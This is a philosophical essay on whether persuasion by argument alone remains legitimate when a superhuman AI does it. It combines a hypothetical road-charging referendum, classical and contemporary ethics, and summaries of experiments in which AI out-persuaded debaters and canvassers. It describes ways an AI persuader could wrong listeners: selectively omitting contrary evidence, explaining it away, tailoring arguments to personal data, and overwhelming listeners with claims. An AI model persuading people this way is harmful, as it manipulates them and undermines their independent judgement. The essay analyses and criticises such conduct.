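# Is Persuasion by Argument Still Legitimate When the Persuader Is a Superhuman AI?

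## Persuasion by argument alone and the question that superhuman skill raises

Rational persuasion means changing another person's mind by giving her reasons. Most people who write about influence treat it as the acceptable way to change minds, and they contrast it with threats, tricks and propaganda to explain what is wrong with them. On this view, someone who hears an argument still decides for herself what to make of it.

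The view took shape when all persuaders were human. Some were much better than others, but only within limits. AI systems may now exceed those limits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found them more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. A superhuman persuader is a system that changes minds by conversation more reliably than the best human persuaders tested against it. If such a system does nothing except argue, is the listener, the person whose belief or decision it is trying to change, still free to judge in the way that made argument seem acceptable?

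### The road-charging case

In a hypothetical example, a town is about to vote on road charging, which would make drivers pay a fee to use certain roads. An undecided resident has a fourteen-minute text conversation with an AI that makes the case for the charge using only arguments and evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran persuasive conversations about policy with a median length of fourteen minutes. They point out that it is hard to get people to talk for that long outside a paid survey, so the resident is more patient than most voters. The case leaves open who set the AI to argue and how much the AI knows about her.

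### What counts as rational persuasion

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, give four conditions:

- the persuader brings it about that the listener adopts some attitude;
- the persuader does so only by giving her reasons for that attitude;
- she adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
- the persuader intends all of this.

Anything that meets all four conditions is rational persuasion, but other things may be too, since Mitchell and Douglas wanted to capture the core cases that nobody disputes.

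The word "only" in the second condition accounts for most of what the conditions exclude. If the AI told the resident that she would lose her parking permit unless she supported the charge, she would have a motive to support it but no reason to think it a good policy. A bribe fails for the same reason. If a reason has to be a real fact that counts in favour of the view, lies and sincere mistakes fail too. Hidden influence, such as an image flashed too briefly for her to notice, presents her with no reason at all.

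Emotional pressure is harder to exclude. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) reports that the philosophers Amelia Godber and Gloria Origgi place appeals to emotion or political identity outside rational persuasion, and that Mitchell and Douglas take a similar view. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who wrote in *Rhetoric* that moving a judge to anger or pity was like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. McKenna accepts that there is a line somewhere but objects to any definition that requires the persuader to state the reasons outright. He argues that a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration gives its viewers reasons to think the practice wrong. This dispute mostly doesn't affect the resident's chat, because the AI states its reasons in writing.

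The third condition concerns what happens in the listener. Suppose the resident stops following the figures, looks out of the window at a queue of cars and decides to vote for the charge. The conversation led to her decision, but not through the AI's reasons. McKenna makes a related point about messages in general, that listeners may accept an argument because it suits their values and not because they assessed it. A reader therefore cannot tell from a transcript whether rational persuasion took place. The resident could hear fourteen minutes of impeccable arguments and either weigh them or give in because there were so many.

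It is disputed whether an AI system intends anything. The case doesn't depend on the answer, because a campaign or company that sets the AI to argue for the charge has its own intention. This leaves a working definition: rational persuasion changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, which the person recognises as reasons and acts on.

### Why argument gets the benefit of the doubt

The usual presumption in favour of argument is that it does not compel. McKenna states this in nearly those words, saying that a good argument may make it rational for the listener to change her mind but leaves the change to her. Milton had linked reason to freedom in the seventeenth century, writing in *The Areopagitica* that God gave Adam freedom to choose along with reason, "for reason is but choosing".

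The presumption in favor of rational persuasion rests on the assumption that the listener can weigh the reasons and say no. It can be rebutted, and Mitchell and Douglas, among others, argue that rational persuasion can sometimes be wrong, but the burden of proof is on whoever objects.

Philosophers commonly hold that an acceptable influence must be easy to resist, and the leading account measures ease by how much effort resisting takes. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'* (2025) argues that textbook cases of rational persuasion fail this test because resisting them can take a great deal of effort. If that is right, the presumption that persuasion by argument is legitimate cannot rest on the idea that refusing an argument takes no effort.

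People who design AI systems have adopted the presumption. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists values for training AI models, and one entry permits influence only through legitimate means, namely evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. It rules out emotional manipulation, exploiting cognitive biases, dark patterns (interfaces designed to trick the user) and astroturfing (faked grass-roots support). The road-charging AI complies, and would still comply if it became ten times better at arguing, because the entry restricts which means an AI may use, not how persuasive they may be. Under a neighbouring entry, models should support people's capacity to form their own beliefs, for instance by presenting several perspectives and encouraging people to verify what they hear. A one-sided advocate would find it harder to comply with that entry.

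### Knowing more, arguing better, producing more

A persuader who uses only reasons can still outmatch a listener in knowledge, skill at argument or volume of output. These advantages often occur together, but they strain the listener's ability to weigh arguments and refuse them in different ways.

The familiar case is a persuader with superior knowledge. A transport economist who explains road charging to the resident knows more than she does, and nobody objects to that in itself. The resident can follow the steps of the argument, but she has to take the premises on trust and cannot tell what the economist has left out. If the AI cites a city where traffic fell after a charge came in, she does not know whether it rose again in other cities. She can weigh only the evidence the persuader has given her. Given time, she can repair some of this by looking things up or asking somebody else.

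Superior skill in argument would remain a problem even if the resident knew every fact that the AI knows. A skilled arguer anticipates objections, has replies ready and frames the question so that those replies look strongest. People ordinarily treat their failure to answer an argument as a sign that the argument is good. This is sensible between equals, but the sign loses most of its value against a much stronger opponent. A club player who loses to a chess grandmaster learns little about whether her position was sound at the start. The resident can still refuse to be convinced, but she would have no answer to give, and she may find it hard to tell her refusal apart from stubbornness.

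A persuader who writes more and faster can overwhelm a listener who is able to judge each argument, because she has too little time to weigh them all. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Readers therefore had about a minute and a half to think while a debater wrote, but the AI sent them more than five times as much text with no pause unless they took one themselves.

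In the same experiments, the AI lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. This suggests that its lead over experts depended on how much it wrote and how fast, at least in text. Even with these limits, the AI would outargue the resident, because a system that only equals a coached championship debater argues far better than most people who vote in a local referendum.

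*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) gives a different list of asymmetries: familiarity (access to the user's personal data), continuity (a record of which tactics have worked on her), strategy, intelligence and authority. The list covers all kinds of influence, including sales tactics and the use of cognitive biases, which an AI limited to argument would have to give up. Such an AI would keep the advantages of familiarity and continuity, because it can still use what it knows about the resident to choose which arguments she hears.

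### The orator, the doctor and the strength of truth

The worry about outmatched audiences is much older than AI. In Plato's *Gorgias*, a fourth-century BC dialogue, the rhetorician Gorgias says that he has often visited the sick with his brother or other doctors and, by rhetoric alone, persuaded a patient to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it if he wanted it.

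Socrates then makes Gorgias narrow his boast. Plato has them agree that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only before a crowd, meaning people who do not know medicine. Among people who do, the orator would have no advantage. So when the audience doesn't know the subject, a speaker who doesn't know it either can be more convincing than one who does.

In this argument, the orator has the skill in speaking, the doctor has the knowledge, and the people who decide have no medical knowledge. An AI might have both the skill and the knowledge. If it knew more about road charging than anyone in the town, Socrates' complaint that the orator only seems to know would not apply. But the resident would still be no better placed to check a traffic forecast than the assembly was to check a treatment. Gorgias's bedside story, in which rhetoric serves the doctor's advice, already shows that the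 skill works for good advice as well as bad, so a patient cannot tell from being persuaded alone whether the advice was good.

Gorgias defends rhetoric by comparing it to boxing. Learning to box gives nobody the right to hit his friends, he says, and the trainer is not to blame if a pupil misuses the skill. This defence places any fault in how the skill is used, and it leaves out the case of a fair-minded boxer whose opponent has no chance.

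*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) describes AI systems as heirs to the sophists, the professional teachers of persuasion with whom Plato quarrelled. It defines sophistry as persuasive but logically invalid reasoning. The road-charging AI raises a different problem because it does not need invalid reasoning to persuade.

Aristotle, Plato's pupil, was more hopeful. He held that true and just things naturally tend to win and are practically always easier to prove and to believe. When judges nevertheless decide wrongly, he thought, the speakers on the right side have themselves to blame. His view assumes that the true side has a reasonably capable speaker, since bad advocacy can lose the advantage that truth provides. He therefore wanted people to learn to argue both sides of a question, so they could see the facts clearly and refute an opponent who argues unfairly.

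Aristotle had in mind an audience of untrained thinkers who could not follow a long chain of reasoning, and he said that some people cannot be instructed at all. He worried less about political debate than about the law courts, because citizens in an assembly decide about their own interests and can guard against speakers who wander off the point. A referendum on road charging would resemble the assembly, but the AI stays on the point, so that guard would not protect voters from relevant arguments they cannot answer.

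Milton claimed more for truth. *History Speaks* recounts that he wrote in 1644 to make Parliament reconsider a 1643 law that required licences for printing. He asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" In his account, truth needs no stratagems, and its champion can let the adversary have the advantage of wind and sun. But this champion is skilled. He has laboured in "the deep mines of knowledge" and drawn up his reasons like an army before he calls anyone out, so the passage does not clearly claim that truth wins whatever the skill of the two sides. Milton also wanted those he called erroneous to have "liberal and frequent audience", which means many hearings with time between them.

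He feared a censor who would keep one side out of the debate. Nobody keeps the case against road charging out of the resident's chat, but she is the only one there to make it, and she has had no time to prepare.

### Five checks on the conversation

Anyone who wants to judge what happened to the resident first needs a standard. Influence is legitimate if it gives the listener no justified complaint about how her mind was changed, whatever she ends up believing. The next thing to establish is how large the gap in skill is. After that come five checks, in this order:

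1. Truth: would the AI have moved her about as far if it had been arguing for something false?
2. Ability to judge: can she tell a good argument about road charging from a bad one, or at least tell whom to believe?
3. Ability to resist: can she hold back her agreement, or end the conversation, when she has no reply?
4. Volume: how many claims did she receive in fourteen minutes, and what would it cost her to check them?
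5. Tailoring: did the AI choose or word its arguments according to what it knew about her?

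## Deciding what would make persuasion by argument wrong

The resident has a grievance only if something about the way the AI changed her mind justifies one. People who write about influence disagree over what that could be. Their answers, stated or implied, come down to six standards:

1. Process: nothing is wrong if the persuader used only reasons.
2. Respect: the persuader must not intrude on the listener's own deliberation out of distrust in it.
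3. Sincerity: the persuader must care whether the reasons are good, and not just whether they work.
4. Candour: the persuader must not hold back evidence that the listener would want to weigh.
5. Reliability: the method must move people towards the truth.
6. Resistibility: the listener must have a real chance of remaining unconvinced.

None of the six depends on an agreed definition of manipulation. That is an advantage, because *An Elusive Concept* (2025) reviews the main attempts to define it and suggests that no definition may work.

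### The case for looking only at the means

Under the process standard, the resident has no grounds for complaint, because the AI gave her reasons and she recognised them and acted on them. The AI's skill in finding those reasons makes no difference under this standard.

The best defence of this view begins with the point that a better arguer gives the listener more to judge with. She finds more relevant considerations, orders them clearly and has answers to the obvious objections. A neighbour does not wrong the resident by offering her one sound argument for the charge, so it is hard to see how an AI would wrong her by offering ten.

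Suppose a physics teacher explains falling bodies so well that every pupil stops believing that weight alone makes things fall faster. She has not wronged them, even though none of them could have beaten her in an argument. A less skilled teacher who left half the class unconvinced would not have shown more respect for the pupils' freedom.

Holding arguments back can be disrespectful. Someone who keeps a good argument from the resident because it might overwhelm her is deciding for her how much she can handle. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from the premise that trying to change people's minds on moral matters by offering them reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* quotes the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who hold that mutual respect demands constructive interaction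 with people one disagrees with. On this view, a rule that made the AI argue less well would protect the resident by treating her as less than a competent adult.

This defence refutes the idea that superior skill is wrong in itself. Anyone who wants a stricter standard must identify something the AI might do that the brilliant teacher does not.

### Wrongs that remain when the persuader gives only reasons

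Mitchell and Douglas don't discuss superhuman skill, but they argue that a persuader can wrong someone while giving her nothing except reasons. They collect five features that philosophers use to explain why threats, deceit and manipulation are wrong:

- the influence interferes with the listener's autonomy, meaning her capacity to decide for herself;
- it leads her into a mistake, such as a false belief or too much weight on a weak reason;
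- it treats her as less than a moral or rational equal;
- it harms her;
- the persuader lacks the standing to influence her in that way.

Each feature makes an influence *pro tanto* wrong, which means it counts against the influence, though something weightier may still justify it. Mitchell and Douglas then look for these features in cases that meet their four conditions for rational persuasion.

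In the plainest case, Daphne has just seen that a shop is closed but wants Charles to believe that it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window lists the hour, that today is a weekday and that none of several regular customers has mentioned a closure. All of this is true and would ordinarily be evidence that the shop is open, so Charles concludes that it is. The road-charging AI could do the same by describing three cities where traffic fell after a charge was introduced and leaving out that it later rose again in two of them.

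A defender of the process standard might reply that Daphne's fault was withholding a fact, and that nothing was wrong with the reasons she gave. That is right, but it concedes that someone who looks only at those reasons will not find the fault.

Standing, or whether someone is in a position to offer another person an argument, is a less familiar idea. Suppose Bertha is deciding whether to end a pregnancy, and Alice, an acquaintance, offers her good reasons for one choice without being asked. Mitchell and Douglas think Alice may do wrong because she barely knows Bertha, or because she speaks before Bertha has had time to think or after she has decided. This concern applies less to a referendum on a road charge, since the charge concerns everyone in the town and the resident's neighbours may argue with her about it. A company from elsewhere that would profit from the charge has a weaker claim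 to her attention.

Their remaining case is a politician who talks about jobs to one audience and gay rights to another, and avoids telling either audience anything that would lose him votes. Mitchell, writing alone, also argues that selecting who sees which arguments is liable to mislead people even when every argument is rational persuasion.

Mitchell and Douglas conclude that online settings make all of these wrongs more likely, more serious or more widespread, because a persuader online can find evidence for almost anything and quickly send it to the people it will move. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts their argument but thinks the setting deserves more of the blame. For example, someone who wants a healthier diet searches online and finds two camps, one for high fat and one for high carbohydrates. The camps disagree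 about which blood marker matters most, and both cite scientific studies. The reader can't weigh the studies, so what she eats for years depends on something as minor as which camp she found first. According to Marin, the harm comes from an environment that encourages people to trust their own reasoning in fields where they lack the skills. Marin would rather stay undecided and follow the family doctor's advice.

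The diet example would work almost as well if the reader had one library book from each camp, because she would be just as unable to weigh the studies. The internet makes her situation common and makes it harder for her to see how badly equipped she is. A private chat with an AI can also hide the resident's lack of expertise from her. She may understand every sentence of a clear explanation of a traffic forecast and wrongly conclude that she can judge the forecast. Marin's remedy is also harder to apply to her, because she has no equivalent of a family doctor for road charging, and the town is holding a referendum so that residents can decide for themselves.

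### Intruding on someone else's thinking

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, even when the reasons are excellent. Philosophers had usually applied that charge only to people who override or trick others for their own good. Tsai argues that it also applies when a persuader acts out of distrust in the listener's ability to recognise or weigh reasons, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in something that is the listener's to decide.

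Tsai's view complicates the appeal to teaching, because part of what makes a teacher brilliant may be knowing when not to persuade. Following Tsai, Mitchell and Douglas say that a teacher who introduces a philosophical idea does well to withhold her own opinion at first, so that the learner can think about the idea for herself.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* supports Tsai's main claim but offers a different explanation, that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to the listener's will. If so, it matters a great deal whether she wanted the conversation. A resident who opens the chat to hear the case for the charge has no complaint of this kind. She would have one if her parking app began arguing with her while she was still reading the council's leaflet, and kept going after she asked it to stop.

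The charge of paternalism also fits some persuaders better than others. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means that the persuader interferes in someone's inquiry to improve that person's beliefs. A campaign that wants the resident's vote may not be trying to do her any good, in which case it isn't paternalistic, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

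Marshall finds a different kind of disrespect in political persuasion. The argument assumes that people keep many of their political beliefs for personal reasons, such as fitting in with family and friends, and that they regard those beliefs as proof of their own good judgement. A persuader can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive, raise them openly, which is uncivil, or work on them covertly, which is manipulative. Marshall concludes that arguing about politics is open to moral criticism, not that people should stop doing it. The argument has less force for the resident, who is undecided and has little pride or social acceptance at stake, than for a committed opponent of the charge whose whole street agrees with him.

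### Using good reasons because they work

A persuader can offer sound arguments without caring whether they are sound. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, discusses the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark that manipulators judge reasons by their effect, not their quality. Mills thought that manipulators therefore pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin replies that good reasons can work as well as bad ones, or better, and that a manipulator will use them when they do.

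Two of Gorin's cases show this. Candidate Green cares only about global warming, but she adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. She then introduces emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones, so her voters had good reasons to support them. In the other case, a speaker gives a friend two months of sensible advice and sound arguments so that the friend will later believe an outrageous lie. The speaker then has to leave the country before telling the lie. If the friend read the speaker's journal a year later, he could reasonably conclude that the speaker had been manipulating him.

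Gorin doesn't hold that manipulation is always wrong, so these cases don't settle whether the listeners have a justified complaint. Pupils have no complaint against a teacher who cares only about her bonus and gives good explanations because they raise exam results. Green and the would-be liar, however, each hide a plan that their listeners would want to know about, and the complaint against them seems to rest on what they hid. Insincerity still matters as a warning, because a persuader who uses good reasons only because they work has no motive to stick to them when bad ones work better.

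This warning can apply to an AI even if the AI has no intentions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* analyses manipulation by the manipulator's reasons for choosing a means of influence. In an AI system, the closest equivalents to those reasons are what its developers rewarded in training and what its operator told it to do. If the developers rewarded only changes of opinion, training will have favoured sound arguments only where they changed more minds than unsound ones.

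### Leaving out what the listener would want to know

A persuader can be sincere and accurate but still selective. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) gives the example of a conversation about abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her pro-choice position. She thinks they would mislead him, so she leaves them out. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It occurs when a persuader argues for something she believes to be true and justified, but deliberately leaves out accurate information that the listener might take as evidence against it, for fear that it will mislead him. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission.

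Breakey thinks this wrongs the listener in three ways. The listener agreed to a discussion but not to having his evidence filtered. The persuader replaces his judgement with her own instead of engaging with it. Any choices he bases on the belief are less his own. The practice also fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only while the listener is unaware of it.

Breakey argues that a listener who doesn't know that anything is missing has no reason to look for it. This is a reply to the objection that the listener is responsible for what he believes and could look things up. The truth of the belief doesn't help much either. If the resident hears nothing about cities where traffic rose again and then reads about one the next morning, she may give up a belief that the full evidence would have supported, and she may stop trusting the source.

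The listener's expectations make a great difference. Nobody expects a salesperson or a campaigning politician to make the other side's case, so a listener who knows whom she is dealing with can allow for what they leave out. The resident knows she is hearing one side if the chat window carries the Yes campaign's name, but not if she asks a general-purpose assistant that favours the charge because somebody has paid for that. Expectations are unclear in cases like Breakey's example of a friend who sells cars, from whom a buyer might expect either frankness or a sales pitch. Breakey holds that a persuader can still manipulate people in such cases, even if the persuader thinks her role is obvious.

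Breakey also excuses a persuader who has time only for her strongest points, though this excuse is weaker in a long discussion. It would be a poor excuse for an AI whose replies were as long as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because each reply would have room for a sentence about the cities where the charge failed.

The candour standard has gaps, however. Breakey does not count emphasis and framing as rational manipulation, yet framing can decide what someone chooses. Gorin describes a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients who have it die, rather than that 90 per cent survive, and she refuses it. Both statements give the same information, so he has hidden no figure from her.

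A very good arguer can also get round the standard by mentioning the contrary evidence and then explaining it away. The road-charging AI could bring up every city where traffic rose again and give a plausible reason why each was a special case. The resident would then have all the evidence but might be no better able to judge it than before. Human persuaders often hide evidence because they can't answer it, so disclosing it would weaken their case. A superhuman persuader could disclose the same evidence with much less damage to its case.

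### Tracking the truth and being able to hold out

The reliability standard covers the case of the AI that explains everything away. By this standard, the resident can complain if the AI would have persuaded her just as well if the claim had been false. Her complaint is about the method, so it can stand even if the AI happened to be right. Conversely, a geology teacher who taught in 1930 that continents do not move was wrong, but she need not have wronged her pupils if her way of teaching usually led them to the truth.

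Persuasion that uses true evidence can still be unreliable. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in which some participants learned that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also saw a petition against that view signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The number of signatures sounds large but is weak evidence. It still cancelled the effect of the 97 per cent figure, and participants' estimates of scientific agreement did not change significantly overall.

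Reliability is harder to apply to values. Whether traffic will fall is a question of fact, but whether it is fair to make drivers pay for cleaner air may have no answer that both campaigns would accept as true. Anyone judging the AI on that part of the argument has to use the other standards.

Resistibility is better understood as the listener's ability to withhold agreement if the argument is poor, and to put off a decision when she has doubts but no reply. The physics pupils could do both, since they could go home unconvinced and drop things off a wall. An argument doesn't wrong someone merely because she can't help believing it. A person who follows the proof that there is no largest prime number cannot remain unconvinced, and she has not been wronged. The effort it takes to refuse can't be the test either, since ordinary good arguments can be hard to resist.

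Time to think is of limited use if the persuader has presented evidence selectively. Someone who suspects that a jingle or an attractive model in an advertisement has swayed her can pause and consider the product more calmly. Breakey points out that this does not help against rational manipulation, which has already affected the reasoning she would use. The resident who closes the chat to think it over also needs evidence from another source.

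### Standards for a persuader whose intentions are disputed

The reliability and resistibility standards survive the defence of the process view, because a brilliant teacher meets both and a superhuman persuader might not. The candour standard survives too, since a good teacher leaves out only what her pupils would expect her to or what she has no time to cover. The respect standard survives most clearly in its objection to unwanted persuasion. Insincerity is still a reason for suspicion. The process standard remains a minimum, because lies and threats are wrong however well the persuader argues.

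Several of these standards depend on the persuader's state of mind. Tsai's paternalist distrusts the listener, Gorin's manipulator is indifferent to the quality of reasons, and Breakey's manipulator believes her own thesis but deliberately withholds something. Mitchell and Douglas limit their account to persuaders who have intentions and leave open whether software can wrong people by persuading them. We can often avoid this difficulty by judging the campaign or company behind the AI, but that works less well when nobody decided what the AI would leave out.

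The alternative is to restate the standard in terms of behaviour. Candour then depends on whether the AI leaves out relevant evidence that it can readily produce for somebody else. This test catches innocent omissions as well as deliberate ones, so a single omission proves little. But if nearly all the omissions favour the charge, the resident has much the same complaint whether or not the pattern was intended. Reliability and resistibility need no restating, because both already concern what happens to listeners.

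These three standards can still lead to different verdicts. Imagine an AI that persuades people only of truths, hides nothing from them and always succeeds. It meets the standards of candour and reliability, and a defender of the process standard would call it the best teacher ever. But Breakey's account of personal autonomy suggests that even demonstrably superior reasoning gives nobody the right to rule another person's thoughts, because each person's reason is there to run her own life. The AI would be informing her thoughts rather than ruling them only if she could have refused a bad argument from it, and its perfect record gives us no way to tell whether she could.

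The transcript of the resident's chat would settle little by itself. What someone would have to observe is different for each standard:

| Standard | What to observe |
|---|---|
| Process | Whether the messages contain threats, bribes, lies or hidden pressure, and whether the reasons she gives for her new view are ones the AI offered |
| Respect | Whether she asked for the conversation, how far she had got in her own thinking, and whether the AI stopped when she wanted it to |
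| Sincerity | What the developers rewarded in training and what the operator instructed the AI to do |
| Candour | What the AI says when someone else asks it for the case against the charge, set beside what it told her, and what the chat window led her to expect |
| Reliability | How far the same AI moves similar listeners when it argues for claims known to be false |
| Resistibility | How many listeners stay unconvinced when its arguments are poor, and whether they can pause, leave and come back later |

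## Measuring how far the persuader outmatches the listener

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Suppose the resident rates her agreement with the road charge at 50 before talking to the AI and 62 afterwards. We can't attribute all 12 points to the AI, because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and the first question may itself have made her think about the charge.

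A control group deals with this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to either a persuasive conversation or a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in how informed or stubborn their members are. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement afterwards. The researchers calculated it with a statistical model that accounted for each participant's initial view, the issue, the number of previous conversations, and differences among persuaders and among listeners.

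An average effect of 12 points may mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a few people changed sides and most didn't move at all. Neither the average nor a transcript shows whether people weighed the arguments or simply gave in.

Ratings are also a poor guide to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. Someone who already supported the charge but would not have voted might vote because of the chat, even if her rating hardly changed.

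This research also covers a narrow range of topics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most of it concerns public policy and uses participants in the United States and Britain. The findings are therefore more relevant to the road-charging case than to a conversation about a loan or an operation.

### AI against debating champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The listeners came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

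Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information. That strategy had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier test of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. All of them competed for bonuses or prizes. The selected laypeople and debaters were also paid for each conversation, and earned more the better they did relative to the AI. Anyone who matched the AI would have received £15 per conversation.

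| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes of £250 to £1,000 | Three hours of live practice in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour; same prizes | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
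| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; same prizes | About eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | £30 an hour; about £10 per conversation; same prizes | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues everyone argued about.

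The AI's effect was about 13 points. That was 4.6 points more than the elite debaters' effect, a larger gap than the 3.6 points between those debaters and people picked more or less at random.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared the debaters with the AI conversations in the same experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an average over three experiments.)

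An average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. The researchers adjusted each estimate towards the average for the persuader's group, because a score based on a couple of dozen conversations or fewer depends a lot on luck. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored clearly higher than the AI, fewer than the roughly sixteen expected from chance alone.

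The lead held on all ten issues. It was slightly larger among listeners who knew less, at 7.0 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge and 5.4 for people three-quarters of the way up. Reading the council's leaflet first would therefore probably protect the resident only a little. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

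### Why the AI won

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The models followed length limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its average length to that of the debaters, about 51 words. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations would get a target of 42 for the rest.

Under these limits, the gap between the AI and the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The conversations had as many turns as before, so the AI's earlier advantage did not come just from longer conversations. Listeners rated the constrained AI's arguments almost 12 points weaker, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell about half as much.

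The limits also cut the AI's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues found that average claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders (an R-squared of 0.89). The R-squared was also 0.89 among the human groups alone and 0.90 among the versions of AI. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from ten claims to twenty adds about as much persuasion as going from twenty to forty.

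Those percentages describe group averages, and a single conversation is far less predictable. There were also only thirteen groups. The evidence that claim density explains the AI's advantage is still fairly good, because the unconstrained AI had no detectable advantage over humans once the researchers accounted for claim density.

The number of claims does not explain everything, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claim density by 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, to fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a constrained AI that made about twelve. Human debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim or to have relied partly on other means. The limits on the AI's speed and length also reduced the number of claims it made while giving people longer to think about each one. The experiment therefore shows that volume and speed together produced the AI's lead, but it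 can't separate their effects.

Whether the claims were true made little difference to the listeners. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the R-squared fell to 0.75, so the total number of claims was the better predictor. Listeners also rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". That rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were actually inaccurate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker may have lowered the figure, but a much more reliable check would still have to raise it a lot to show that these listeners were good at spotting falsehoods. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

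### Donations, and what was left months later

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each listener talked about the charity with a canvasser or an AI for about ten minutes, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to it.

Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is better established.

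In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. The objection is fair, because a doorstep canvasser typically asks for the donor's own money, while the listeners here were giving away part of a bonus they had just received.

The donation study is also less useful than the others for judging persuasion by argument alone. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But listeners' ratings of the AI and the canvassers differed most on whether their partner had helped them plan how to act and had built up their commitment, which are familiar sales techniques. The researchers acknowledge that listeners may have rated a partner who convinced them higher on everything. Without the transcripts,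 it is hard to know whether the AI persuaded people to donate by giving them reasons.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers collected 2,782 new sets of attitude ratings from the listeners. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. When listeners to the charity appeals received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

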